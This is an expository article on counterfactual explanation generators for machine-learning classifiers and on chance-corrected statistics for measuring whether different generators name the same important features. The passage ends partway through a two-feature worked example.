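# Do Different Counterfactual Explanation Methods Point to the Same Important Features?

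## Counterfactual explanations and the methods that generate them

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to be different about a case for an automated decision to change. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, the area of machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable. Researchers have applied them mostly to decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan or bail, or whether to treat a patient as at risk of diabetes. Many algorithms now generate these explanations. If two algorithms name different features for the same decision, it is unclear which features mattered, and few studies have measured how often this happens.

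### One refused loan

The decisions come from a classifier, a trained model that assigns each case to a class, such as loan granted or loan refused, based on its recorded features. In *NICE*, Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) illustrate the idea with a classifier that uses only two features, income and age. A 39-year-old woman with an income of $32,000 applies for a loan, and the classifier refuses her. On a chart with income on one axis and age on the other, every possible applicant is a point. The decision boundary is the line that separates the points the classifier would approve from those it would refuse. If the woman's income were $8,000 higher and her age were the same, her point would be on the approved side of the line.

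The factual instance is the actual applicant, who is 39 years old and earns $32,000. The altered applicant earning $40,000 is a counterfactual, and it is valid because the classifier puts it in the desired class. A generator is an algorithm that takes a classifier and a factual instance and returns counterfactuals.

The same illustration includes other counterfactuals besides the raise. One changes both her income and her age, and another increases her age to 140. All of these are valid, so a generator needs another criterion to choose among them. Generators differ in that criterion and in how they search for counterfactuals.

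Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) popularized the idea through a legal argument in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They proposed counterfactuals as a way to give people a usable account of automated decisions under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, without anyone having to disclose or even understand how the model works internally. In their stock example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with an income of £45,000. They argue that a counterfactual should ideally change as little as possible, so that it describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different.

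The counterfactual holds everything else about the applicant fixed, which real life rarely does. People who earn more have often also changed jobs or grown older. In their paper on the *counterfactuals* software package, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) therefore warn that a counterfactual built without causal knowledge is in general unsuitable as a plan of action, though it can still show which features locally affect the classifier's output. The question of which features are important concerns this second use.

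### Turning "closest" into an objective

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues solve an optimisation problem. Write $x$ for the factual instance, $x'$ for a candidate, $f(x')$ for the score the model gives the candidate and $y'$ for the score the applicant needs. The search then looks for

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x').$$

The squared term is the prediction loss, which shrinks to zero as the candidate's score approaches the target. The term $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the candidate and the real applicant, and it keeps the changes small. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction loss counts relative to the distance, and the procedure raises it step by step until the candidate's score is close enough to the target. The search resembles ordinary training, except that it adjusts the data and keeps the model's weights fixed.

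For the distance they suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a value of feature $k$ and that feature's median in the data. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a common scale. If incomes typically lie $10,000 from the median and ages ten years from it, a $10,000 raise costs as much as ten years of waiting. Adding up absolute differences (the L1 norm) also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, where squared differences tend to spread it over all of them. On a dataset of law students, the squared version moved the students' earlier grade average along with their entrance exam score, and the L1 version left the grade average alone.

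The search starts from a random candidate and adjusts it to reduce the loss, so different runs can produce different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues keep the best result of several runs and note that the others can serve as a set of alternatives.

Alternatives of this kind may be near-duplicates. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built variety into the objective itself. Their generator, DiCE, searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ at once:

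$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{yloss}\big(f(c_i),y\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j)}.$$

The first sum is again a prediction loss, averaged over the set. DiCE uses a hinge loss, which under its formula drops to zero once the predicted probability reaches about 0.73, safely past the boundary. A squared loss with a target of 1 would keep pushing the case deeper into the approved region, which would require larger changes. The second sum is the average distance from the factual instance. For numerical features, the distance follows Wachter and colleagues. For categorical features, such as occupation, it is 1 if the value differs and 0 otherwise.

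The last term, which is new, rewards diversity. The determinant of $K$ measures how far apart the counterfactuals are, and the minus sign means that a larger spread is rewarded. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$, the determinant is $1-1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if $d$ is 1, and close to 1 if they are far apart. The drawback is that a varied set has to extend further from the applicant. Mothilal and colleagues found in their experiments that DiCE's counterfactuals did lie further out than those of the same method without the diversity term. They chose $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=1$ after trying a grid of values.

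DiCE is also the name of a software library, whose documentation lists random sampling, genetic search and a lookup of training cases alongside the gradient method. Two studies that report results for "DiCE" may therefore have used quite different search methods.

### Proximity, sparsity and plausibility

Researchers usually describe counterfactual generators as optimising proximity, sparsity and plausibility. Proximity is how close the counterfactual lies to the factual instance under a chosen distance measure. Sparsity is how few features it changes. Plausibility is how closely it resembles real data, so a counterfactual that makes an applicant 140 years old is implausible.

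Sparsity measures how many features a counterfactual changes, but not how much it changes them. Brughmans and colleagues observe that a counterfactual that requires a $200 raise is as sparse as one that requires a $10,000 raise, since each changes one feature. Still, methods that rank well on sparsity usually rank well on proximity too. When they ranked ten generators on 40 datasets, the correlation between the sparsity and proximity ranks was between 0.76 and 0.85, depending on the distance measure and the classifier.

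Plausibility has no agreed measure. Some researchers use the distance to the nearest few training cases. Others train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a case and then rebuilds it, and use its rebuilding error, because it rebuilds cases unlike its training data less accurately. Plausibility also tends to conflict with the other two, since a point just over the boundary may be close to the applicant but unlike any real person.

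### How generators search

Wachter and colleagues' method and the original DiCE use gradient descent. They compute the direction in which a small change to the features would most reduce the objective, take a step that way, and repeat. This requires a model whose output varies smoothly, as a neural network's does. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, has no gradient to follow. A generator can approximate one by querying the model repeatedly, but this is slow. In tests by Brughmans and colleagues, the version of DiCE that needs no access to the model's internals took about two minutes per explanation for a neural network and over half an hour for a random forest.

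A much simpler approach is to use a real person as the counterfactual. The What-If Tool (WIT), an interactive program from Google, returns the training case most similar to the applicant among those the classifier puts in another class. This case is called the applicant's nearest unlike neighbour. The basic version of NICE, a generator by Brughmans and colleagues, does nearly the same, but it considers only neighbours that the classifier has classified correctly and scales the distances slightly differently. Since the counterfactual is an actual case, it is plausible by construction. However, it is rarely sparse, because two real people usually differ in many features.

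The other versions of NICE start from the same neighbour but copy only some of its values. Suppose the applicant has six features and the neighbour differs from her in the second, third and fifth. NICE builds three hybrids, each of which is the applicant with one of those values replaced by the neighbour's. It scores the hybrids and keeps the best, say the one with the fifth feature replaced. If the classifier still rejects that hybrid, NICE tries replacing the second or the third feature as well, and so on until the class changes. In the worked example of Brughmans and colleagues, the class changes once the fifth and second features have been replaced, so the third keeps its original value. The basic version, which returns the neighbour whole, would have changed all three.

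Each version of NICE defines the best hybrid differently. NICE (sparsity) takes the hybrid that moves the score furthest towards the other class. NICE (proximity) takes the one with the largest movement per unit of distance, and NICE (plausibility) also weighs how well an autoencoder can rebuild the hybrid. All of them always find a valid counterfactual, because in the worst case they end up at the neighbour. SEDC, an older generator, follows the same greedy procedure as NICE (sparsity) but fills in each feature's average or most common value instead of a neighbour's. If SEDC replaces every feature, it arrives at a sort of average applicant, so it always succeeds when the target class is the one the classifier gives that applicant, and may fail otherwise.

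Genetic generators evolve a population of candidate counterfactuals. GeCo (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) starts with only the factual instance. It creates variants by changing feature values (mutation) and by combining the changes of two candidates (crossover), keeps the fittest, and repeats until the top candidates are all valid and another round produces no better ones. Fitness favours few changes, and the distance can be a weighted combination of the share of features changed, the average size of the change and the largest single change. An analyst can also impose rules, for example that age may only increase and that a higher degree must add more than four years to age. CERTIFAI instead samples candidates on the far side of the decision boundary and evolves them back towards the factual instance (*Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, 2024).

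Most of these methods require someone to decide in advance how to weigh proximity against plausibility. MOC, a genetic algorithm by Dandl and others, avoids this by treating validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility as separate goals. It returns every candidate for which no other candidate is at least as good on all four goals and better on at least one. This can produce dozens of counterfactuals for a single case.

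Finally, some generators learn what realistic cases look like and use that knowledge to guide their search. CFproto adds a term to a gradient objective that pulls the counterfactual towards a prototype, a representative example of the desired class. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues explain in *CARLA* that generators such as REVISE and CLUE train a generative model that produces a whole case from a short code, then search among the codes rather than the features. Income and years in a job tend to rise together in the data, so changing the code tends to change both. This helps plausibility but makes it hard to change one feature alone.

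The average ranks that Brughmans and colleagues report for explanations of a neural network support most of this. Ranks range from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). CBR in the table is a neighbour-based method that allows at most two changes.

| Generator | How it searches | Sparsity | Proximity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE (basic) | nearest real instance | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 |
| WIT | nearest real instance | 5.33 | 5.34 | 3.11 |
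| NICE (sparsity) | greedy replacement | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 |
| NICE (proximity) | greedy replacement | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 |
| NICE (plausibility) | greedy replacement | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 |
| SEDC | greedy replacement | 3.16 | 4.10 | 5.31 |
| CBR | adapted real instance | 4.39 | 5.34 | 6.66 |
| DiCE | gradient | 3.67 | 4.85 | 6.61 |
| CFproto | gradient with prototype | 5.35 | 4.08 | 5.86 |
| GeCo | genetic | 7.43 | 7.95 | 6.09 |

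GeCo is designed to change few features, yet it ranks last for sparsity. Much of this is probably due to the scoring, which gave a generator the worst rank for any case where it found no counterfactual. GeCo found none in more than half the cases. The same rule lowers the rank of CBR, which places behind DiCE even though it cannot change more than two features.

NICE did well in the test by Brughmans and colleagues, who also designed the method. Dandl and colleagues compared MOC, NICE and WIT on six datasets and found that MOC made fewer and smaller changes than NICE, while NICE stayed closer to the training data. WIT again changed the most features. They concluded that no existing method is superior in all situations, and both sets of results are consistent with that.

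None of these ranks shows whether generators agree. For example, two generators can tie for sparsity by changing exactly two features each, even if they change completely different features.

### From counterfactuals to important features

Comparing generators by the features they identify as important requires a way to derive importance from a counterfactual. The simplest is the change set, which is the set of features whose values differ between the factual instance and one counterfactual. For the applicant who needs an $8,000 raise, the change set contains only income. A change set doesn't rank its features, so one that changed slightly counts as much as one that changed a lot.

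A ranking requires several counterfactuals for the same case. Mothilal and Tan (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, score each feature by its change frequency, the share of the generated counterfactuals that change it. For feature $j$ and counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$,

$$\mathrm{freq}(j)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[c_{i,j}\neq x_j\big],$$

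where the bracket counts 1 if the value has changed and 0 if it has not. The thought behind it is that a feature which keeps turning up in small changes that flip the decision must matter to the decision. Take an invented applicant with four features and five counterfactuals:

| Counterfactual | Income | Loan amount | Existing debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | changed | | | |
| 2 | changed | changed | | |
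| 3 | | changed | changed | |
| 4 | changed | | changed | |
| 5 | changed | changed | | |
| **Change frequency** | **0.8** | **0.6** | **0.4** | **0** |

Income ranks first, then loan amount, then existing debt, with age last. The frequencies add up to 1.8, which is the average number of features that a counterfactual in this set changes. So a generator that changes many features in each counterfactual will produce high scores overall, whatever the classifier does.

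Mothilal and Tan average the score over sets of different sizes, typically from one to eight counterfactuals, and average again over many cases to describe the whole model. The DiCE documentation gives the example of one person whom a classifier places in the low-income class. Across ten counterfactuals, type of employer and education each score 0.6, occupation 0.5, gender 0.2 and marital status 0.1, while race, age and working hours score zero.

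A feature can have a change frequency of zero because the method was not allowed to change it. In an example by Dandl and colleagues, MOC produced 22 valid counterfactuals for one credit applicant. All 22 changed the loan amount, giving it a change frequency of 1. Age and length of employment scored zero, but only because the researchers had set MOC to keep them fixed.

Most researchers who ask about feature importance use attribution methods, which score each feature's contribution to the model's output, rather than counterfactuals. The two attribution methods usually used for comparison are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results near the case. Its coefficients are the importance scores. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players.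 It treats the features as the players and scores each one by its average contribution to the output across the combinations of other features it could join. Neither method has to find a change that flips the decision, so a feature can have a high LIME or SHAP score even if no small change to it would have got the applicant her loan.

Change sets and change frequencies let us compare generators, though measuring agreement takes some care. Suppose a bank keeps the same classifier and the same refused applicant but swaps one generator for another. The question is whether the new generator identifies the same features. In the invented example, a generator that returned only counterfactual 3 would identify the loan amount and the applicant's debts but not income, the top-ranked feature.

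## Measuring whether two methods name the same features

A bank that swaps one generator for another can compare them in two ways. It can take one counterfactual from each and compare the sets of features they change, or collect many from each, turn them into feature scores and compare the rankings. Both comparisons are easy to misread, mainly because generators change different numbers of features. A method that changes almost every feature will overlap with any other method, while one that changes a single feature will miss most of what the others change.

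### One person, two counterfactuals

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) introduced three measures for change sets in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*. Two of the researchers had also designed NICE. The paper's worked example uses Adult, a dataset of census records, and a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier predicts that a 26-year-old widow does not. The generators run on her case include CFproto, which is gradient-based, and WIT, which returns a real person's record. An empty cell in the table means the value stays the same.

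| Feature | Original | CFproto | WIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of employer | local government | self-employed | |
| Marital status | widowed | | never married |
| Relationship | other relative | own child | unmarried |
| Race | Native Alaskan/American | | Black |
| Sex | female | male | |
| Age | 26 | 44 | 29 |
| Census weight | 195,693 | 90,688 | 197,932 |
| Education | 1st–4th grade | doctorate | |
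| Education number | 9 | 15 | |
| Occupation | craft and repair | other service | handlers and cleaners |
| Capital gain | 0 | | |
| Capital loss | 0 | | |
| Hours per week | 40 | 51 | |
| Native country | France | Portugal | Ecuador |

The census weight is the number of people in the population her record represents, so it is a sampling statistic, not a fact about her.

CFproto changes ten of the dataset's 14 features and WIT changes seven. Both methods change relationship, age, census weight, occupation and native country. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of features the two methods change, $a$ and $b$ their sizes, $r=|A\cap B|$ the number of features they share, and $d$ the number of features in the dataset. Here $a=10$, $b=7$, $r=5$ and $d=14$.

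| Measure | Formula | CFproto (A) and WIT (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | $r/d$ | 5/14 = 35.7% |
| Jaccard similarity | $r/(a+b-r)$ | 5/12 = 41.7% |
| Feature disagreement of A with B | $(a-r)/a$ | 5/10 = 50% |
| Feature disagreement of B with A | $(b-r)/b$ | 2/7 = 28.6% |
| Feature span | $(a+b-r)/d$ | 12/14 = 85.7% |
| Feature exclusion | $1-r/d$ | 9/14 = 64.3% |

Jaccard similarity measures overlap by dividing the number of features that both methods change by the number that either method changes. Brughmans and colleagues preferred feature disagreement, the share of one method's changed features that the other leaves unchanged, because it can differ depending on which method is the starting point. For example, WIT leaves out half of the features that CFproto changes, but CFproto leaves out only two of the seven that WIT changes.

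Span and exclusion can be computed for any number of methods. Span is the share of features that at least one method changes, and exclusion is the share that at least one method leaves unchanged. They measure how much someone who can choose the method can control which features an explanation includes or omits. For 12 of the 14 features, someone choosing between CFproto and WIT could get an explanation that includes the feature.

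The value for exclusion differs from the 57.1% (8/14) that Brughmans and colleagues print. Their formula counts every feature except the five that both methods change, which gives 9/14, or 64.3%. Exclusion for two methods is also one minus the proportion of shared features, which they print as 35.7%, and this gives 64.3% too. The other values in the table that they print match the counts. The error is in the illustration, and there is no sign that it affected their results for whole datasets.

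A second oddity, which matters more for reading their pairwise results, is that they call the share of shared features a "scaled L0 distance", although a larger value under their formula means the methods are more alike. The values they report can't come from that formula, because each method scores 0 against itself, where the formula would give the relative size of its own change set. The values behave like a true distance, the share of features on which two counterfactuals differ, so small values mean similar counterfactuals.

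### How much overlap chance would produce

Suppose someone replaced WIT's change set with seven features drawn at random from the 14. Each of CFproto's ten features would have a 7 in 14 chance of being among them, so on average the two sets would share five. The same argument works for any sizes. Each of the $a$ features in $A$ lands in a random set of size $b$ with probability $b/d$, and adding up these probabilities gives

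$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{ab}{d}.$$

In *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, Kuncheva (2007) derived this baseline for sets of equal size. She studied feature selection, the choice of which features to train a model on, where repeated runs often return different subsets. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) stated the assumption for sets of different sizes, which is that each set keeps its size and every set of that size is equally likely.

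Dividing by $a$ gives the feature disagreement to expect from chance:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{a-r}{a}\right]=1-\frac{b}{d}.$$

The expected value depends only on how many features the second method changes. It is $1-7/14$, or 50%, for CFproto with WIT and $1-10/14$, or 28.6%, for WIT with CFproto. These are exactly the observed values. The difference between them comes entirely from the sizes of the methods' change sets, not from which features the methods choose.

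The full distribution of the overlap is that of coloured balls drawn from an urn without replacement (the hypergeometric distribution):

| Features shared by random sets of 10 and 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3.5% | 24.5% | 44.1% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

WIT's seven features and CFproto's ten must overlap by at least three, because there are only 14 features to choose from. Chance would put all seven of WIT's features among CFproto's ten about once in 29 tries, so even a complete overlap in one case couldn't settle whether two methods agree. The observed overlap matches the chance average, so it is no evidence of agreement beyond what the set sizes produce. It also doesn't show that the methods choose at random, since each follows its own search.

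Jaccard similarity has the same problem. Two random sets of two features out of 14 have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.10, while two random sets of ten have an average of 0.56. A researcher who compared a study of generators that change few features with a study of generators that change many could therefore find a large difference in agreement, even if agreement in both studies was no higher than chance. For CFproto and WIT, the average expected by chance is 0.424 and the observed value is 0.417.

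### Correcting for chance

Kuncheva gives a general recipe for the correction: subtract the expected overlap from the observed one, and divide by the largest possible excess. The overlap can't exceed the smaller set, so for sets of different sizes the recipe becomes

$$C=\frac{r-ab/d}{\min(a,b)-ab/d}.$$

The score is 0 at the chance average, positive above it and negative below. For CFproto and WIT it is $(5-5)/(7-5)=0$.

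One drawback is that $C$ reaches 1 whenever the smaller set lies inside the larger, even if the two differ a great deal. Pearson's correlation avoids this. Code each feature as 1 if a method changes it and 0 if not, and the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros is

$$\rho=\frac{rd-ab}{\sqrt{ab(d-a)(d-b)}}.$$

The plain correlation between two feature sets averages 0 for random sets of fixed sizes and reaches 1 only if the sets are identical. If the sets have equal sizes, it equals Kuncheva's index. In *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, Nogueira and Brown (2016) listed the properties that such a measure should have and found that the correlation has all of them, though researchers had overlooked it in favour of more complicated measures.

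Another correction, by Lustgarten, divides by the range of possible overlaps instead. *Ensemble feature selection with data-driven thresholding for Alzheimer's disease biomarker discovery* gives the formula. Applied to three pairs of change sets drawn from 14 features, the measures compare as follows:

| Pair | Jaccard | C | Pearson | Lustgarten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes 10 and 7, five shared | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
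| Sizes 10 and 7, seven shared | 0.70 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Sizes 7 and 7, identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Lustgarten's score doesn't distinguish the last two pairs, which makes it a poor choice here. Pearson's correlation is the best single summary. $C$ is a useful supplement for the narrower question of whether the method that changes fewer features picks them from those the other method changes. Neither measure is defined for a method that changes every feature or none, because such a method doesn't select among features.

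### More than two methods

A feature escapes exclusion only if every method changes it. For $n$ methods, therefore,

$$\text{exclusion}=1-\frac{|A_1\cap A_2\cap\dots\cap A_n|}{d}.$$

A single method that changes few features is enough to bring exclusion close to 100%. In the Adult example, NICE (sparsity) changes only capital gain, so any group of methods that includes it has an exclusion of at least 13/14, or 92.9%, whatever the others do. If every method changed only capital gain, they would agree perfectly and exclusion would still be 92.9%. The averages above 99% that Brughmans and colleagues report over 40 datasets are therefore weak evidence of disagreement, though they do show how easily someone could keep a given feature out of an explanation.

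Span can't fall when someone adds a method, and neither can exclusion. Values for ten methods are therefore not comparable with values for four. Chance baselines help here too. If the methods picked independently at random, the expected span would be

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{a_i}{d}\right).$$

Nine of the ten generators found a counterfactual for the widow. They changed 10, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 2, 1 and 1 features. Together they changed 13 of the 14 features, a span of 92.9%, leaving out only capital loss. Random sets of the same sizes would cover 13.8 features on average, so the high span does not by itself show wide disagreement.

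The nine change sets form 36 pairs, which share 70 features in total, counting a feature once for every pair that shares it. The chance formula predicts 58.9, so there is some agreement beyond chance across the whole group. However, four of the nine methods are versions of NICE, and two pairs of those versions returned the same counterfactual. The six pairs within the NICE family share 11 features, compared with 4.4 expected by chance, while the other 30 pairs share 59, compared with 54.5. More than half of the excess over chance therefore comes from agreement between versions of one algorithm.

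Nogueira and colleagues condense such a comparison into one number. If $\hat p_f$ is the share of the $n$ methods that change feature $f$, and $\bar k$ is the average size of a change set, their index is

$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1d\sum_{f}\frac{n}{n-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}.$$

The numerator is small if nearly all the methods or nearly none change each feature. The denominator is the value expected if the methods chose features at random. For the nine generators the index is 0.07, where 1 would mean identical change sets. For CFproto and WIT alone it is −0.05 rather than 0 because the formula uses the average size of the change sets, which lowers the index when the sizes differ, as they do here (ten and seven features).

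The index equals Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, when each method is treated as a rater that marks every feature as changed or unchanged. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) applies the same statistic to the top-ranked features of a group of models that interpret street scenes. Nogueira and colleagues use a scale from the statistical literature on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. They also derive confidence intervals, but these assume that the feature sets are independent samples from one procedure, and sets from a hand-picked list of generators with four versions of NICE do not meet that assumption.

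### From change sets to rankings

Research on attribution methods mostly compares rankings. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) based its measures on interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, 18 also looked closely at the order of those features, and 19 at whether each feature counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable.

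Their basic measure is feature agreement. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the $k$ highest-ranked features of two methods,

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if its contribution has the same direction in both, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same direction. Each count is again divided by $k$. Krishna and colleagues add two measures for a chosen set of features: Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, and pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Kendall's tau is a rescaled version of the latter. With $P$ pairs in the same order, $Q$ pairs in opposite order and no ties,

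$$\tau=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q},$$

which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Two unrelated rankings average 0, so tau needs no further correction.

None of the ranking measures works on a single pair of change sets. CFproto's ten changed features are all tied for first place, as are WIT's seven, so software has to choose CFproto's "top five" from 252 possible sets. Feature agreement is 100% if it picks the five shared features for both methods, and 0% if it picks the five that only CFproto changes. NICE (sparsity) changed only one feature, so the other four in its top five would be features it didn't change.

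The direction of change can be compared between single counterfactuals, at least for numeric features. CFproto and WIT both raise the widow's age, but CFproto lowers her census weight and WIT raises it. The other three features that both methods change are categorical, and the methods give each one a different new value. Two methods can therefore name the same feature but change it in different ways.

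Rankings become possible once each method supplies many counterfactuals, because change frequencies differ from feature to feature. Take the invented loan applicant's change frequencies and add a second generator:

| Feature | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Loan amount | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Existing debt | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Age | 0 | 0 |

The top two are income and loan amount for the first generator, and existing debt and income for the second. Feature agreement at $k=2$ is 0.5, and rank agreement is 0 because neither position matches. Four of the six pairs are in the same order, so tau is 0.33. Pearson's correlation, computed on the frequencies $x_j$ and $y_j$ themselves, is

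$$\rho=\frac{\sum_j(x_j-\bar x)(y_j-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_j(x_j-\bar x)^2\sum_j(y_j-\bar y)^2}}=0.66.$$

It is higher than tau mostly because both generators leave age unchanged. If an analyst had forbidden both to change age, this would not count as agreement. Without age, tau falls to −0.33 and Pearson's correlation to −0.5, so the two generators look opposed.

Features can also be ranked by measures other than change frequency. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) generates 50 altered cases that flip the decision and 50 that fail to. For each numerical feature, it fits a smooth curve to the values in each group and gives a higher score the less the two curves overlap. Such scores rarely tie, whereas change frequencies from ten counterfactuals can take only 11 values. But the result then depends on the scoring rule as well as on the generator.

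### Why seven out of seven always agree

Top-$k$ agreement has a chance level as well. Both lists have $k$ features, so random lists share $k^2/d$ on average, and dividing by $k$ gives an expected feature agreement of $k/d$. The corrected score is

$$\frac{\text{feature agreement}-k/d}{1-k/d}.$$

In the two-generator example, $k/d$ is 2/4, so the agreement of 0.5 is exactly what chance predicts.

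Krishna and colleagues show their main results for COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants that has seven features. Their top-$k$ measures use $k=5$, so two random lists share 5/7 of their features on average, or 71.4%. Agreement below 60% is impossible, because two lists of five out of seven must share at least three. According to Brughmans and colleagues, feature agreement between pairs of attribution methods ranged from 79.1% to 100%. After correction for chance, the lowest value becomes 0.27.

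Brughmans and colleagues also cite a feature agreement of 100% at $k=7$, which they say contrasts starkly with the high disagreement they found among counterfactual generators. This contrast is not evidence that counterfactual generators disagree more than attribution methods do. There are only seven features, so the top seven include all of them, and any two methods agree completely even if they rank the features in opposite order. Krishna and colleagues note in an appendix that feature agreement equals one by definition when $k$ covers the full set.

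The baseline also affects comparisons between datasets. For a classifier of news articles, Krishna and colleagues set $k$ to 11 words, a quarter of the average text, so chance agreement is about 25%. One pair of gradient-based methods reached 61% agreement. That is well below the 79.1% from COMPAS, but after correcting for chance, the news score is higher, at about 0.48 against 0.27. Ranking results by raw agreement can therefore put them in the wrong order. This comparison doesn't show that methods agree more on text, because it uses a fairly good pair on the news data and the worst pair on COMPAS.

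The chance level for rank agreement is $1/d$ for any list length $k$, because two random rankings have the same feature in a given position with probability $1/d$. That is 14% on COMPAS and 5% on German Credit, a loan dataset with 20 features. Krishna and colleagues found lower rank agreement on German Credit than on COMPAS and suggested that more features leave more possible orderings. The difference in chance levels accounts for part of such a gap, even if the methods behave the same way on both datasets. They also found that rank agreement on COMPAS falls as $k$ grows, which the chance level can't explain because it stays at 14%.

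### A protocol for comparing generators

A comparison should give every generator the same trained classifier, factual instances, desired class and list of features it may change. Features that no generator may change should be left out of $d$, or they will count as agreement.

Each generator should also supply the same number of counterfactuals per case, because a method that returns more of them will seem to name more features. If a generator changes a certain feature in 10% of its counterfactuals, that feature has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent ones.

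For continuous features, the researcher has to decide how large a change must be to count. GeCo moved the widow's census weight from 195,693 to 195,695, which counts as much as a new occupation if every change is counted. WIT changed the same feature by about 1%. If changes below 5% of the original value don't count, WIT has six changes and shares four with CFproto, compared with 4.3 expected by chance, and $C$ drops from 0 to −0.17. The researcher should fix the threshold before seeing the results and also report the results for at least one other threshold.

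Correlated features raise a similar problem. Education and education number are two codings of one attribute, and CFproto changes both. Merging them leaves 13 features, of which CFproto changes nine, and $C$ rises to 0.07. For features that are related but not duplicates, the Zucknick measure counts a partial match when one method changes a feature and the other changes a closely correlated one. *A Multicriteria Approach to Find Predictive and Sparse Models* gives the formula. The measure's chance level isn't $ab/d$, so a researcher would have to estimate it by drawing random sets.

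The comparison also needs a rule for cases where a method finds no counterfactual. CBR found none for the widow, and Brughmans and colleagues don't state how they scored such cases. Treating a failure as an empty change set would make exclusion 100% and CBR's feature disagreement with any other method undefined (zero divided by zero). It is better to compare two methods only on cases where both succeed, and to report how often each fails, because the remaining cases may be the easy ones.

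A comparison of rankings should treat tied features as tied. It can use a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, or average top-$k$ agreement over random ways of breaking them. Breaking ties by alphabetical or column order would favor the same features in every method's ranking and so create artificial agreement.

Researchers should compute agreement for each case first and then average it. Suppose one generator changes income for the first applicant and debt for the second, and another generator does the reverse. Each generator changes each feature in half the cases, so their averages match even though they disagree about both applicants. The feature disagreement expected by chance can be calculated from published set sizes, because within a dataset the expected disagreement of $A$ with $B$ is one minus the average share of features that $B$ changes.

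No single measure is enough, because the result can depend on the measure. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated runs of SHAP on one credit dataset. The distance between the lists of scores almost never exceeded its random baseline, but the top three features differed by more than their baseline in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and sampling method. The baseline for rankings adds random swaps to a shared order, so it represents noisy copies of one ranking rather than unrelated rankings. Repeated runs of the same counterfactual generator can also serve as a baseline, since two different generators can hardly be expected to agree with each other more than one agrees with itself.

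The uncertainty should reflect the number of datasets, because 200 cases from one dataset share a classifier and a set of features and so are not 200 independent tests of whether two generators agree in general. The researcher can take one average per dataset and compute an interval from the spread of those averages. Duplicate datasets should count once. Among the 40 datasets that Brughmans and colleagues used, "diabetes" and "pima" both have 768 cases, eight features and the same class balance, and "chess" and "kr_vs_kp" both have 3,196 cases and 36 features. Each pair is evidently the same data under two names, so treating all 40 as separate would make the interval too narrow.

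## Why valid counterfactuals for one decision can differ

Two generators can change different features for the same refused applicant and both be correct, because they use different criteria to choose among the valid counterfactuals. With only two features, we can work out exactly which counterfactual each criterion leads to.

### Six objectives applied to one case

Mothilal and Tan use a classifier with two continuous features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. Its output is 1 if

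$$0.45x_1+0.1x_2\ge 0.5$$

and 0 otherwise. The factual instance is $(1,1)$. Its score is 0.55, so a counterfactual has to lower the score by just over 0.05. The amounts below are for the boundary itself, and a valid counterfactual lies a hair beyond it.

A generator that minimises total change (the L1 distance) lowers $x_1$ alone, by $0.05/0.45\approx 0.111$. A unit of $x_1$ changes the score 4.5 times as much as a unit of $x_2$, so shifting any of the change to $x_2$ would increase the total.

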